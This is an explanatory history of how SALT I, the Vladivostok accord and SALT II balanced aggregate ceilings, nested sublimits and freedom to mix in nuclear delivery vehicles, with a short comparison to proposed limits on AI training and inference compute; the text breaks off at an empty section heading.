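# Aggregate ceilings, nested sublimits and freedom to mix: SALT II, START and limits on AI compute

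## What ceilings, sublimits and freedom to mix are

In a series of agreements that began in 1972 and ended when New START expired in 2026, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) set numerical limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. Negotiators of such agreements must decide whether to cap only the total number of weapons, leaving each side to choose which kinds to keep, or also to cap some kinds within that total. SALT II, the 1979 treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped both the total and some of the kinds within it. Since 2023, researchers have proposed limits on the computing power used for AI, and anyone drafting such a limit faces the same choice.

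Most of the nuclear limits applied to delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons to their targets. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in an underground silo, and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) serves a similar purpose at sea. Heavy bombers are long-range aircraft such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95. SALT II counted missiles by their launchers (silos or submarine tubes) because a satellite can photograph a silo but not the missile inside it.

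### The rules in simple notation

Write x₁ for the number of ICBMs a country has, x₂ for its SLBMs and x₃ for its heavy bombers. An aggregate ceiling, A, is one limit on the sum:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ A

If the treaty stops there, the country has full freedom to mix: it may divide A among the three categories as it chooses. A sublimit, S, is a smaller limit on one category inside the ceiling:

x₁ ≤ S, with S below A

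A sublimit narrows each side's freedom to mix but does not remove it. The SALT II text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* gives each side "the right to determine the composition of these aggregates", first for the overall ceiling and again for the smaller limits inside it.

One-way mixing allows substitution in one direction only. Suppose a country starts with five ICBMs, three SLBMs and two bombers, and may replace ICBMs with SLBMs but not the reverse. Its ICBMs can never exceed five, and its ICBMs and SLBMs together can never exceed eight. The 1972 agreement had such a rule. Its third article, as given in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement*, allowed new submarine launchers to replace old land-based ones.

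The table applies the three rules to a toy treaty with a ceiling of ten and, in the third column, a sublimit of four on ICBMs.

| ICBMs, SLBMs, bombers | Ceiling of 10 only | Ceiling of 10, at most 4 ICBMs | One-way mixing from 5, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | yes | no | no |
| 5, 3, 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 4, 4, 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 2, 5 | yes | yes | no |
| 4, 4, 3 | no | no | no |

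If only the ceiling applies, the country can fill all ten places in 66 ways. The sublimit rules out the 21 that have five or more ICBMs and leaves 45. One-way mixing leaves six, because the country can choose only how many of its five ICBMs to replace, from none to all five.

Nested sublimits sit one inside another, so that an item in the innermost category counts against every limit around it. With two of them the rules become:

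x₁ ≤ S₂
x₁ + x₂ ≤ S₁
x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ A, with S₂ below S₁ and S₁ below A

Suppose the three limits are 4 for ICBMs, 7 for ICBMs and SLBMs together, and 10 for those missiles and bombers together. A country with four ICBMs, three SLBMs and three bombers has filled every limit. It can still replace an ICBM with an SLBM, or either of them with a bomber, but it cannot replace a bomber with a missile or an SLBM with an ICBM. Once nested limits are full, they therefore allow mixing in only one direction, from more restricted categories to less restricted ones. SALT II nested four limits this way (820 within 1,200 within 1,320 within 2,250), and the innermost applied to one kind of ICBM.

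### MIRVs, heavy missiles and throw weight

That kind was the ICBM with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. A reentry vehicle carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere, and a missile with MIRVs releases several, each aimed at its own target. The United States deployed the first such ICBM, the three-warhead Minuteman III. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with three types. The largest, the SS-18, had flown with ten warheads by the time the two sides signed SALT II.

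A missile's throw weight is the combined weight of its reentry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any devices for getting past defences. SALT II's negotiators defined a heavy missile as an ICBM with a greater launch weight or throw weight than the heaviest light ICBM then in service, which was the Soviet SS-19. In practice the term meant the Soviet SS-9 and its successor, the SS-18.

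American officials worried about throw weight because a country with the right technology can use it to carry more warheads. Early in 1973 James Schlesinger, then head of the CIA, told President Nixon that the Soviet Union had a four-to-one advantage in ICBM throw weight. If Soviet engineers matched American technology, he said, they could put 20 small warheads on each missile of the SS-9 class and six on each of the smaller SS-11s, for a total of about 12,000. He thought they were more likely to put 12 on each SS-9-class missile and three on each SS-11, which would be better suited to destroying American silos. The exchange is in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*.

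### Two forces of different shape

The Soviet force relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the American force was spread across land, sea and air. This difference shows only faintly in a count of delivery vehicles but much more clearly in a count of warheads. The table lists warhead projections from the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) alongside the vehicle numbers that the two governments declared when they signed SALT II.

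| | US vehicles, June 1979 | Soviet vehicles, June 1979 | US warheads, mid-1980s (projected) | Soviet warheads, 1985 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 (46%) | 1,398 (56%) | 2,154 (15%) | 6,654 (80%) |
| SLBMs | 656 (29%) | 950 (38%) | 6,560 (47%) | 1,500 (18%) |
| Heavy bombers | 573 (25%) | 156 (6%) | 5,190 (37%) | 140 (2%) |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 | 13,904 | 8,294 |

The Soviet warhead column is a forecast of a force larger than any likely SALT II treaty would have allowed, so its total is probably too high, but the proportions matter more here. If a treaty had allowed each side 2,200 warheads on ICBMs, then on these projections the United States would have given up nothing and the Soviet Union about two thirds of its land-based warheads. A sublimit on bombers would have burdened the United States instead.

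A limit is binding when it changes what a party would otherwise have done, so the same number can bind one side but not the other. At the same 1973 meeting, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said that a limit of 6.5 million pounds on missile throw weight would not constrain the United States at all but would force the Soviet Union to scrap many of its big missiles. He said a limit of four million pounds would start to cut into the American Trident submarine programme as well. Kissinger called 6.5 million ideal but doubted that the American negotiator could get it.

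Freedom to mix was attractive for the same reason. It lets two countries with different forces accept an equal ceiling without either having to rebuild its forces to match the other's. *SALT II*, a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, records that when American officials went into the talks in 1972, their basic position was equal totals of delivery vehicles with freedom to mix. Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, objected that equal numbers of vehicles, or even of warheads, would not make American missiles safe while Soviet throw weight was so much greater.

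### Why land-based MIRVs caused the most concern

In the 1960s, an attack on missile silos would have used up more missiles than it destroyed. Each missile carried one warhead, and some would have failed or missed. An attacker who fired all 1,000 of his missiles at 1,000 silos would have had none left, while some of the enemy's missiles survived.

With MIRVs the ratio can favour the attacker. If each missile carries m warheads and the attacker aims w of them at each silo, one missile threatens m/w silos, so a missile with ten warheads threatens five silos at two warheads each. The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos, so an attacker needed 2,108 warheads to aim two at each, or 211 missiles with ten warheads apiece. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) quotes almost the same number from a claim common in American debate in the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union would soon be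 able in theory to destroy about 90 percent of American ICBMs by firing as few as 210 of its own 1,400. The United States could not have done the same to the Soviet Union, because aiming two warheads at each of 1,398 Soviet silos would have taken 2,796 warheads, and American ICBMs carried 2,154.

A MIRVed missile in a silo is also a tempting target, since two incoming warheads may destroy ten. This gives each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. SLBMs and bombers caused much less fear of a first strike. Schlesinger dismissed the Poseidon, the main American submarine missile of the time, as too weak and inaccurate to destroy a silo. Bombers take hours to arrive, so the other side has time to launch.

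An overall cap on launchers does little about this. If both sides in the example had cut their ICBMs to 500, a hundred ten-warhead missiles could still have threatened every silo on the other side. Kissinger told Nixon that the real threat came from the number of accurate MIRV warheads, not the number of launchers, and that American forces might become more vulnerable as they shrank. This was the argument for a separate limit on MIRVs.

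### What the arithmetic assumes

An attack that threatens five silos may destroy fewer, depending mostly on the accuracy of the warheads. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a one-megaton warhead with an error of 1,200 feet had less than a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, the strength it assumed for Minuteman silos. With an error of 600 feet, the chance rose to almost 90 percent.

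Then there is reliability, which the Office put at 75 percent for the SS-18. The second warhead serves mainly as insurance against the failure of the first. It adds little destruction of its own, because the blast, heat and debris from one nuclear explosion can wreck another warhead arriving nearby, an effect known as fratricide. Let r be the reliability of each warhead and k the chance that a single explosion destroys the silo. If the two warheads come from different missiles, so that they fail independently, and only one can explode, the silo's chance of destruction is

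k × (1 − (1 − r)²)

If r is 0.75, the bracket is about 0.94. The attacker can then expect to destroy 4.2 silos per ten-warhead missile fired if k is 0.9, and 2.3 if k is 0.5.

The calculation also holds only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land. If the defender launches on warning or during the attack, the warheads hit empty silos, and no attacker could be sure that the defender would wait.

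In the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) simulations, 264 SS-18s with eight warheads each destroyed about 40 percent of American ICBMs with an error of 1,500 feet and about 55 percent with an error of 1,200 feet. Only missiles accurate to 600 feet, which CBO did not expect before the mid-to-late 1980s, destroyed more than 90 percent. Even then, there was a 5 percent chance that 250 or more American ICBMs would survive. The submarines at sea and the bombers on alert would survive in any case.

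Soviet archives have since shown that the more alarming estimates were wrong. Podvig found that the improved missiles deployed from 1979 had errors of roughly 350 to 400 metres, while American intelligence had estimated 220 to 280 metres. The warheads on the ten-warhead SS-18 yielded half a megaton each, a third of what the Congressional Budget Office had assumed for the eight-warhead version. Podvig estimates that the Soviet force's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. The Air Force had thought in 1972 that the danger to Minuteman was grossly exaggerated, according to the OSD Historical Office. But the negotiators who wrote the sublimits did not have the Soviet test data, and every gain in accuracy would make the ratio of warheads to silos more dangerous.

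### The same choice for AI

Compute is the calculation used to train or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as additions or multiplications, or in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they work. In a training run, a developer produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and inference can use many of the same chips, so limits on compute raise the same choice as limits on missiles, between a single ceiling and a ceiling with sublimits inside it. A government that capped only a developer's total compute would leave the developer free to use it for one enormous training run, thousands of small ones or inference. If the government's main worry is the most capable new models,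 some of these uses are more dangerous than others, which is a reason to add a smaller limit on the largest runs. Developers can also change the mix much faster than countries could with missiles, because moving chips from inference to training takes far less time than building a submarine.

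## The first ceilings and the Vladivostok accord, 1972–1974

The Interim Agreement, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, was the first limit on American and Soviet long-range missiles. It froze missile launchers for five years at about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States. The agreement covered ICBMs and SLBMs but not bombers, and it did not limit MIRVs.

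Within those totals, neither side could dig new ICBM silos or convert a silo for light missiles into one for heavy missiles, which held the Soviet heavy force at about 300. Each side could replace old ICBMs with submarine missiles, but not the reverse. The Soviet Union could go from 740 submarine launchers to 950 if it gave up 210 older launchers. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a March 1974 meeting, Brezhnev told Kissinger that this exchange was a real sacrifice. Kissinger replied that the old missiles were "dying of old age", and Brezhnev answered that they could still carry atomic weapons.

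The freeze on silos still let each side enlarge a silo's dimensions by 10 to 15 percent and put a better missile in it. In September 1974 the CIA's director, William Colby, told Gerald Ford, who had succeeded Nixon the month before, that the Soviet Union was rebuilding SS-11 silos to hold the new SS-17 and SS-19. Both missiles had at least twice the SS-11's throw weight. Kissinger argued at the same meeting that the freeze had still held numbers down, because digging new silos would have been cheaper for the Soviet Union than rebuilding old ones. Fred Iklé, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that the two cost about the same. The State Department Office of the Historian has published the minutes.

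### The demand for equal totals

Kissinger thought the unequal numbers mattered little. In his talking points for the September meeting, *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1974), he noted that the United States had not planned to add missile launchers during the five years, that its lead in bombers and its MIRV programme were untouched, and that the Soviet Union had stopped adding heavy missiles. He admitted that the Soviet advantage on paper was unfortunate.

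Congress took the numbers more seriously, and when it approved the agreement in 1972, it adopted an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson that, as Schlesinger later put it, required equal numbers in the next treaty. When SALT II opened, the United States proposed equal totals that included bombers. Counting bombers narrowed the gap to about 2,500 Soviet weapons against 2,200 American ones. The Soviet Union would have to scrap 300 weapons to close it, or the United States would have to add 300 it did not plan to have.

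Soviet negotiators refused to accept reductions. They argued that they deserved a larger total because of America's forward-based systems. These were nuclear-armed aircraft in Europe, in Asia and on carriers that could reach Soviet territory but did not count as strategic weapons. In March 1974 Brezhnev showed Kissinger a map with more than half of the European part of the Soviet Union within range of the forward bases and ships. Soviet officials also cited the nuclear weapons of Britain, France and China.

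Schlesinger did not accept this. He told Ford that the Soviet Union had 600 medium- and intermediate-range missiles, as well as many medium bombers, and he doubted that the United States and its allies were ahead in such weapons. Kissinger thought one difference favoured the Soviet argument, since the American weapons could hit the Soviet Union but most of their Soviet counterparts could not hit the United States.

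### Throw weight and "freedom to mix to sea"

When the talks on totals stalled, American officials turned to the missiles they feared most, the MIRVed ICBMs. Kissinger proposed to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, that each side limit the total throw weight of these missiles to 1.3 million pounds. That limit would have allowed all 550 Minuteman IIIs the United States planned, but only about 240 Soviet SS-19s. The proposal would have banned the SS-17 and the SS-18.

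Early in 1974 two of Kissinger's advisers worked out what to offer if Moscow wanted more. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, set out three options:

- If the Soviet Union accepted 1.3 million pounds, the United States would hold its MIRVed submarine missiles to the 2.1 million pounds it already had.
- If the Soviet Union wanted up to 2.4 million pounds, the United States would insist on "freedom to mix to sea". It could then put MIRVs on more submarine missiles instead of on more Minutemen.
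- If the Soviet Union wanted still more, or no sublimit at all, the United States would deploy Trident II, a much larger submarine missile.

Under the second option, the higher limit equalled 1,000 Minuteman IIIs, 450 more than the United States planned. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt preferred to use most of the extra allowance for 240 new submarine missiles, with a combined throw weight of a million pounds. As in 1972, this would have substituted submarine missiles for land-based ones. The two men saw little value in the third option, writing that once each side had five or six million pounds of MIRVed throw weight, the idea of limiting it became "somewhat ludicrous".

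Lodal and Sonnenfeldt also wanted to ban the SS-18. American intelligence thought the Soviet Union might be able to deploy 50 to 100 more of them than a limit allowed before anyone noticed, and the missile was so large that cheating on this scale would matter. In exchange, they were willing to give up long-range missiles for bombers and perhaps the new Trident submarine. They thought American submarine programmes were probably Kissinger's strongest source of leverage.

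### The Soviet objection to sublimits

Kissinger took a version of this plan to Moscow in March 1974. Each side would put its MIRVed ICBMs at only three sites, which would allow 500 Minuteman IIIs and about 300 SS-19s. Brezhnev answered with a total of 1,000 MIRVed missiles for each side. At first he said this meant land-based missiles, but his assistant then conferred with him and Gromyko, and Gromyko corrected the offer to cover land and sea together. From then on Brezhnev insisted that each side would decide for itself where to put its missiles. Kissinger said any total would have to come with an agreed number on land. Brezhnev replied that it was too early to set that number.

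The offer became 1,100 missiles for the United States and 1,000 for the Soviet Union, again without sublimits. The Americans turned it down because they would have had to stop almost at once while the Soviet Union caught up. Kissinger later told Ford that Brezhnev had disliked the American plan because the United States wanted to restrain the technology the Soviet Union was good at, but not the technology it was good at itself.

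At the summit in June and July, Nixon and Kissinger proposed 1,150 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 750 for the Soviet Union. They had dropped the sublimit on land-based missiles. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Crimea, Kissinger tells Brezhnev he can divide the 750 between land and sea as he sees fit. But Kissinger still wanted no MIRVs on heavy missiles. Brezhnev said the unequal numbers violated equality. The next day Gromyko said that the American remarks about heavy missiles were "not for serious discussion", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 1 July.

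In talking points for Ford's meeting on 7 October (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, *NSC Meeting, 10/7/1974*, 1974), Kissinger concluded from these talks that Soviet leaders were "adamantly opposed to anything smacking of a sublimit" on their MIRVed ICBMs and would not let the United States dictate the shape of their forces. He thought they objected less to limits on heavy ICBMs, because they had accepted the principle in 1972, and that the United States could probably negotiate on those limits.

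The conversations support his first point better than his second. Moscow had accepted a limit on the number of heavy missiles in 1972 and never tried to escape it, but Gromyko had just refused to discuss a limit on how many of them could carry MIRVs. Soviet leaders did not oppose all sublimits. Like the Americans, they favored limits on the other side's best weapons over limits on their own. In March Brezhnev had proposed that the United States abandon its new B-1 bomber if the Soviet Union abandoned a bomber of its own, and in July Gromyko wanted both the B-1 and Trident "strictly limited".

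### The options of October 1974

Kissinger brought four options to the National Security Council on 18 October. The table gives their terms, taken from his paper for the meeting, *Meeting of the National Security Council* (1974). "Heavy systems" are heavy ICBMs and heavy bombers counted together.

| Option | Total delivery vehicles by 1985 | Limit on MIRVed missiles | Limit on heavy systems |
|---|---|---|---|
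| A. Equal totals | 2,000 each | none | 300 heavy ICBMs each |
| B. Equal totals and equal throw weight | 2,000 each | 4 million pounds of throw weight each | 250 each |
| C. Offsetting advantages | US 2,000, USSR 2,200 | US 1,300, USSR 1,050 | 250 each, no MIRVs on heavy ICBMs |
| D. Choice of two packages | 2,000 or 2,200 | 1,300 with the lower total, 1,050 with the higher | 250 each, no MIRVs on heavy ICBMs |

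Option A left the greatest freedom to mix. Kissinger thought it "could hardly be called arms control", because it would allow the Soviet Union to put MIRVs on up to 1,800 missiles, the number American analysts expected without an agreement. He also feared that if the United States suddenly lost interest in MIRV limits, Moscow would suspect a secret American plan to put MIRVs on everything.

Option B would have changed Soviet forces most. It limited total throw weight, so each side could choose its own mix of missiles, but heavier missiles used up more of the limit. An SS-18 counted for about 14,000 pounds and an SS-19 for about 7,000. With four million pounds, the Soviet Union could have had about 600 SS-19s and no MIRVs at sea, or 40 SS-18s, 380 SS-19s and 240 submarine missiles. The United States could have kept all 1,286 of its planned MIRVed missiles because they were much lighter. Kissinger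 put the chance of negotiating this option at "close to zero".

Options C and D allowed the Soviet Union more vehicles and the United States more MIRVs. Under D, each government would choose between the same two packages, a smaller total of vehicles with many MIRVs or a larger total with fewer MIRVs. Kissinger expected the Americans to take the first and the Soviets the second, so the result would hardly differ from C. But both governments would have equal rights, which might help with critics at home.

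On 7 October Ford's advisers had already argued over whether equal totals mattered so much, in a discussion recorded by the State Department Office of the Historian. Schlesinger said that once a country had 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, another 300 added little, while an unequal total would look like American inferiority. Ford was not persuaded and said he would happily defend an agreement that gave the United States 300 more MIRVed missiles. Kissinger pointed out that if 300 extra MIRVed missiles added little, 200 extra Soviet launchers could do little harm. Schlesinger replied that more launchers meant more targets for an enemy to hit, and that people noticed them.

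Ford also asked why the United States should want a right to more weapons if Congress would not pay for them. Schlesinger said that a treaty lasting until 1985 would bind later administrations in different political conditions. He added that keeping old bombers and submarine missiles could take the American total as high as 2,600 for about a billion dollars a year.

### The bargain at Vladivostok

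Ford and Brezhnev met at a sanatorium near Vladivostok on 23 November 1974. In Moscow the month before, Brezhnev had suggested a total of 2,400 for each side, with a letter from Ford promising that the United States would not build its last 200 before the end of 1985. Kissinger thought such a letter would be dangerous if Congress did not know about it and might not bind the next president. The Americans proposed instead to write the delay into the agreement, which would limit them to 2,200 until the end of 1983 and 2,400 after that.

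The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day shows how little military value the American side saw in the last 200. Brezhnev asked about an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more MIRVs for the whole period. Kissinger said he would prefer it on strategic grounds, since the extra American weapons would be old and of little use against the Soviet Union. But he and Ford agreed that they could not win support for it at home. Gromyko answered that the Soviet public would also have questions about American bases in Europe, French and British weapons, and the American fleet in the Mediterranean. Ford offered to give up the submarine base at Rota, Spain, to meet part of this complaint.

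After a break, Brezhnev proposed full equality, with 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each side, no delay and no letter. Kissinger asked if there were any other restrictions, and Brezhnev said no. Kissinger then asked about the B-1. "No sub-limit?" he said, and reminded Brezhnev of three they had discussed: 250 B-1s, 288 launchers on Trident submarines and 180 heavy missiles with MIRVs. The American notetaker, who also recorded some of what the Soviet officials said to each other, heard Gromyko prompt Brezhnev that there should be complete freedom to mix. Brezhnev told the Americans that each side could divide its missiles between land and sea as it liked, and put MIRVs on either kind.

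This removed two possible limits on American weapons as well as one on Soviet weapons. Two questions remained: how to count bombers that carried several missiles, and whether to limit MIRVs on heavy ICBMs. Ford offered to drop the American demand for a limit on MIRVed heavy missiles if the Soviet Union agreed to count each bomber as one unit, whatever it carried. Brezhnev objected that an aircraft with ten missiles was not one weapon. Nobody, he said, could look at six bottles on a table and claim to see only one. Ford replied that a heavy missile with many warheads raised the same problem. Gromyko reminded him that Moscow had just given up its margin of 200 launchers, and called this an enormous concession. They stopped after midnight.

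The next morning, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 24 November, Ford agreed to count long-range ballistic missiles on bombers individually. Brezhnev wanted to count every missile with a range of 600 to 3,000 kilometres and ban any with a longer range. Ford said he could accept the ban if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on no more than 200 heavy missiles.

Kissinger told the Soviets that a limit on heavy missiles with MIRVs would make no strategic difference but would help Ford politically. They disagreed among themselves about the proposal. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, argued for accepting it because the Soviet Union would not want MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles anyway. Gromyko told Brezhnev that any such limit was out of the question. Brezhnev agreed that the Soviet Union should keep the right to deploy more, even if it might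 not use it. Schlesinger had made a similar argument for an equal American total.

After a break of almost an hour, Brezhnev gave up his ban on the longest-range missiles, and Ford gave up the limit of 200. Kissinger joked that he would bet any amount that the Soviet Union would never put MIRVs on more than 200 heavy missiles. Four years later, the Congressional Budget Office simulated an attack that used 264 such missiles.

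### What the accord allowed

On 10 December Kissinger handed Dobrynin a written summary of the terms, the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*. The limits would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985:

- Each side could have 2,400 ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers in total.
- At most 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs.
- A bomber would count as one vehicle unless it carried missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, in which case each of those missiles would count as one.

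Within the limit of 1,320, each side could choose "the types and numbers of missiles" that carried MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs counted the same whether it was in a silo or a submarine, and whether it had three warheads or eight. The rule for bombers was much stricter because each long-range missile they carried counted separately, so 120 bombers with 20 missiles each would have filled the entire overall ceiling of 2,400.

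The accord also limited freedom to mix by keeping the 1972 rules on silos. A country could replace silos with submarine launchers or bombers, but it could not dig new silos to replace submarine launchers or bombers, or convert light-missile silos for heavy missiles. The Soviet heavy force thus stayed at about 300 missiles, though all of them could now carry MIRVs. The United States had no comparable missiles and no right to build silos for them.

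The Soviet Union had dropped its claim to a larger total as compensation for forward-based aircraft, along with its demand for special limits on the B-1 and Trident. The United States had stopped trying to cut the heavy missiles or keep MIRVs off them, and had promised to leave Rota. The summary left room for later disputes over cruise missiles, because it used the term "air-to-surface missiles" where Ford had referred to ballistic ones, and over a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, which it did not mention.

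### The complaint that 1,320 was too high

Iklé had raised the main objection to the accord before it was reached. At the meeting on 7 October, he warned that an agreement should not just ratify what the two sides already planned, because that would reward the Soviet military. After Vladivostok, Jackson and other critics complained in public that the ceilings were too high to restrain either side.

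The American numbers support them. The United States planned 550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidon missiles and 240 Tridents, a total of 1,286 missiles with MIRVs, 34 fewer than the limit. Its total of delivery vehicles was also falling toward 2,000. To reach 2,400, the United States would have had to keep old bombers and submarine missiles that its planners wanted to retire.

Kissinger answered that critics should compare a limit with what each side could build without one, and not only with current plans. He had made this argument to Brezhnev in June and repeated it at Vladivostok, saying that the United States could put MIRVs on another 450 Minutemen and continue from there. Those missiles would have brought the American total to 1,736. His October paper projected up to 1,800 MIRVed missiles on the Soviet side without an agreement. By this measure, the limit reduced each side's possible force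 by more than 400 missiles.

This is a fair point about the Soviet Union, although the projection was uncertain. In September the CIA had judged that the Soviets could have only about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980. The point is weaker for the United States, because General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had told Ford in October that the country already had more MIRV capacity than it needed. Giving up the 450 extra Minutemen was therefore not much of a sacrifice.

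The limit also did not fall on the land-based missiles that American officials most wanted to restrict. The CIA expected the Soviet Union to convert about 600 SS-11 silos for new missiles, and perhaps another 300 for the SS-18. If all 900 missiles had MIRVs, the Soviet Union could still put MIRVs on 420 submarine missiles before reaching the limit of 1,320. With six warheads on each smaller missile and eight on each SS-18, the most that Soviet engineers had tested by then, the 900 could carry 6,000 warheads. That was nearly three times the number needed to aim two at every American silo. Because the Soviet Union could choose its own mix, it could keep all 900 and make any cuts among its submarine missiles, which worried Washington least.

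## How SALT II gained its sublimits, 1975–1979

The Vladivostok accord set two main limits, one on all delivery vehicles and one on missiles with MIRVs. The treaty that President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 had four, each nested inside the one before it, and it also froze the number of heavy missiles. Most of the change came between March and September 1977. The table gives the limits at each stage. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) is a small pilotless jet that a bomber releases far from its target.

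| | All delivery vehicles | MIRVed missiles and ALCM bombers together | MIRVed missiles | MIRVed ICBMs | Heavy ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok accord, November 1974 | 2,400 | none | 1,320 | none | no new launchers |
| American proposal, March 1977 | 1,800–2,000 | none | 1,100–1,200 | 550 | 150 |
| American position, May 1977 | 2,160 | none | 1,200 | none | 190 with MIRVs |
| Soviet offer, September 1977 | 2,250 | 1,320 | 1,250 | 820 | no new launchers |
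| Treaty, June 1979 | 2,250 | 1,320 | 1,200 | 820 | no new launchers |

### What should count

American and Soviet delegations began turning the accord into a treaty early in 1975. Their November draft, now in the Ford Presidential Library, still had one article limiting the total and one limiting MIRVs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main disagreements were over cruise missiles and the Soviet bomber that Americans called the Backfire. Both disputes were about what counted toward the limits of 2,400 and 1,320, which meant little until the two sides agreed on that.

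The Vladivostok rule for bombers counted each long-range missile separately. Soviet officials applied it to every kind of missile, while American officials applied it only to ballistic missiles. A B-52 with 20 cruise missiles would therefore have counted as 20 toward the total under the Soviet interpretation and as one under the American interpretation.

In January 1976 Kissinger discussed a compromise with the Soviets. In Dobrynin's version, recorded in *159. Memorandum From Robert Hunter of the National Security Council Staff*, each bomber with cruise missiles would count as one MIRVed missile, and the cruise missiles could fly no more than 2,500 kilometres. The Soviet transcript in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), shows that by March 1977 Gromyko wanted a B-52 to count as one MIRVed missile but a B-1 as three, because the B-1 was a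 better aircraft.

Gromyko also tied the rule for counting MIRVs to cruise missiles. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the Americans wanted to count every missile of a type as MIRVed once its owner had tested that type with MIRVs. Gromyko had agreed to this in July 1975, but only if the two sides settled the cruise-missile question. He reminded Vance that it made a difference whether a country had tested a missile with MIRVs once or 100 times.

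The Backfire would count towards the total only if it was classed as a heavy bomber rather than a medium one. American officials argued that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. Gromyko answered that by this standard the Phantom, an American fighter, would count as a strategic bomber too. Ford's advisers looked for a compromise. Scowcroft (1976), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT*, described an opening position that would have exempted any Backfire built before 3 October 1977 and counted the rest.

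Carter's negotiators gave up on counting the Backfire bomber and asked for promises about its use instead. Gromyko complained that they were offering the Soviet Union something it already owned, but on 22 September 1977 he read Vance a statement containing such promises. *182. Memorandum of Conversation*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes the statement. In it, the Soviet Union gave the Backfire's radius of action as 2,200 kilometres and promised not to extend it to reach American territory, by refuelling or any other means, or to increase the bomber's production rate. When Carter asked the next day what the rate was, Gromyko told him that American experts already knew.

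Brezhnev gave Carter a written version at the signing in Vienna. *The Selling of SALT*, a 1979 defence of the treaty by Christman, an American army officer, put the production rate at 30 a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could add almost 200 Backfires outside the ceiling by the end of 1985.

### The proposal of March 1977

Carter came to office wanting lower limits than Ford had accepted. He spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages, according to the *Preface* to the SALT II documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, believed the Soviet officials who had told him in public and in private that they would not change their position. He told Cyrus Vance, the new secretary of state, "This bird won't fly" (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011).

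On 28 March Vance handed Gromyko two proposals. The comprehensive one contained four limits, one inside another:

- 1,800 to 2,000 delivery vehicles in total
- 1,100 to 1,200 missiles with MIRVs
- 550 ICBMs with MIRVs
- 150 modern heavy missiles

Neither side could develop new ICBMs, improve its existing ones or deploy mobile ones, and each could test its ICBMs only six times a year. Cruise missiles could have ranges of up to 2,500 kilometres, but among aircraft, only heavy bombers could carry those with ranges above 600 kilometres. The Backfire would stay outside the total as long as the Soviet Union did not deploy it as a strategic weapon.

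The limit of 550 MIRVed ICBMs matched the number of Minuteman IIIs in the American force. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to build about 920 MIRVed ICBMs without a limit, so it would have had to give up 40 percent of them. It would also have lost half of its heavy missiles, a type the United States did not have. In return, the United States offered to cancel the M-X, a large new ICBM, and to stop improving the Minuteman. The ceiling of 1,100 to 1,200 MIRVed missiles was also lower than the 1,286 the United States planned to have. Based on the forces the two countries declared in 1979, an overall limit of 2,000 delivery vehicles would have removed about 500 Soviet vehicles and 280 American ones.

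Gromyko rejected the proposal on 30 March, saying that it violated the Vladivostok understanding and that Moscow could not accept it under any conditions. Two days earlier, he had asked what would stop the next president from discarding Carter's agreements if Carter could set aside Ford's. He had also warned that deep cuts would revive Soviet complaints about forward-based systems and allied nuclear weapons.

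The Soviet Union also objected to the proposal's terms on cruise missiles. The United States was ahead in cruise missile technology, and the proposal would have let it deploy missiles with a range of 2,500 kilometres on land, at sea and on heavy bombers without counting them against the MIRV limit. Gromyko wanted a ban on land- and sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

Vance's second proposal kept the Vladivostok figures of 2,400 and 1,320 and left cruise missiles and the Backfire for later. Gromyko thought delay would favour the Americans, since a weapon becomes much harder to limit once a country has deployed it. Moscow rejected this proposal too.

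### From heavy missiles to all MIRVed ICBMs

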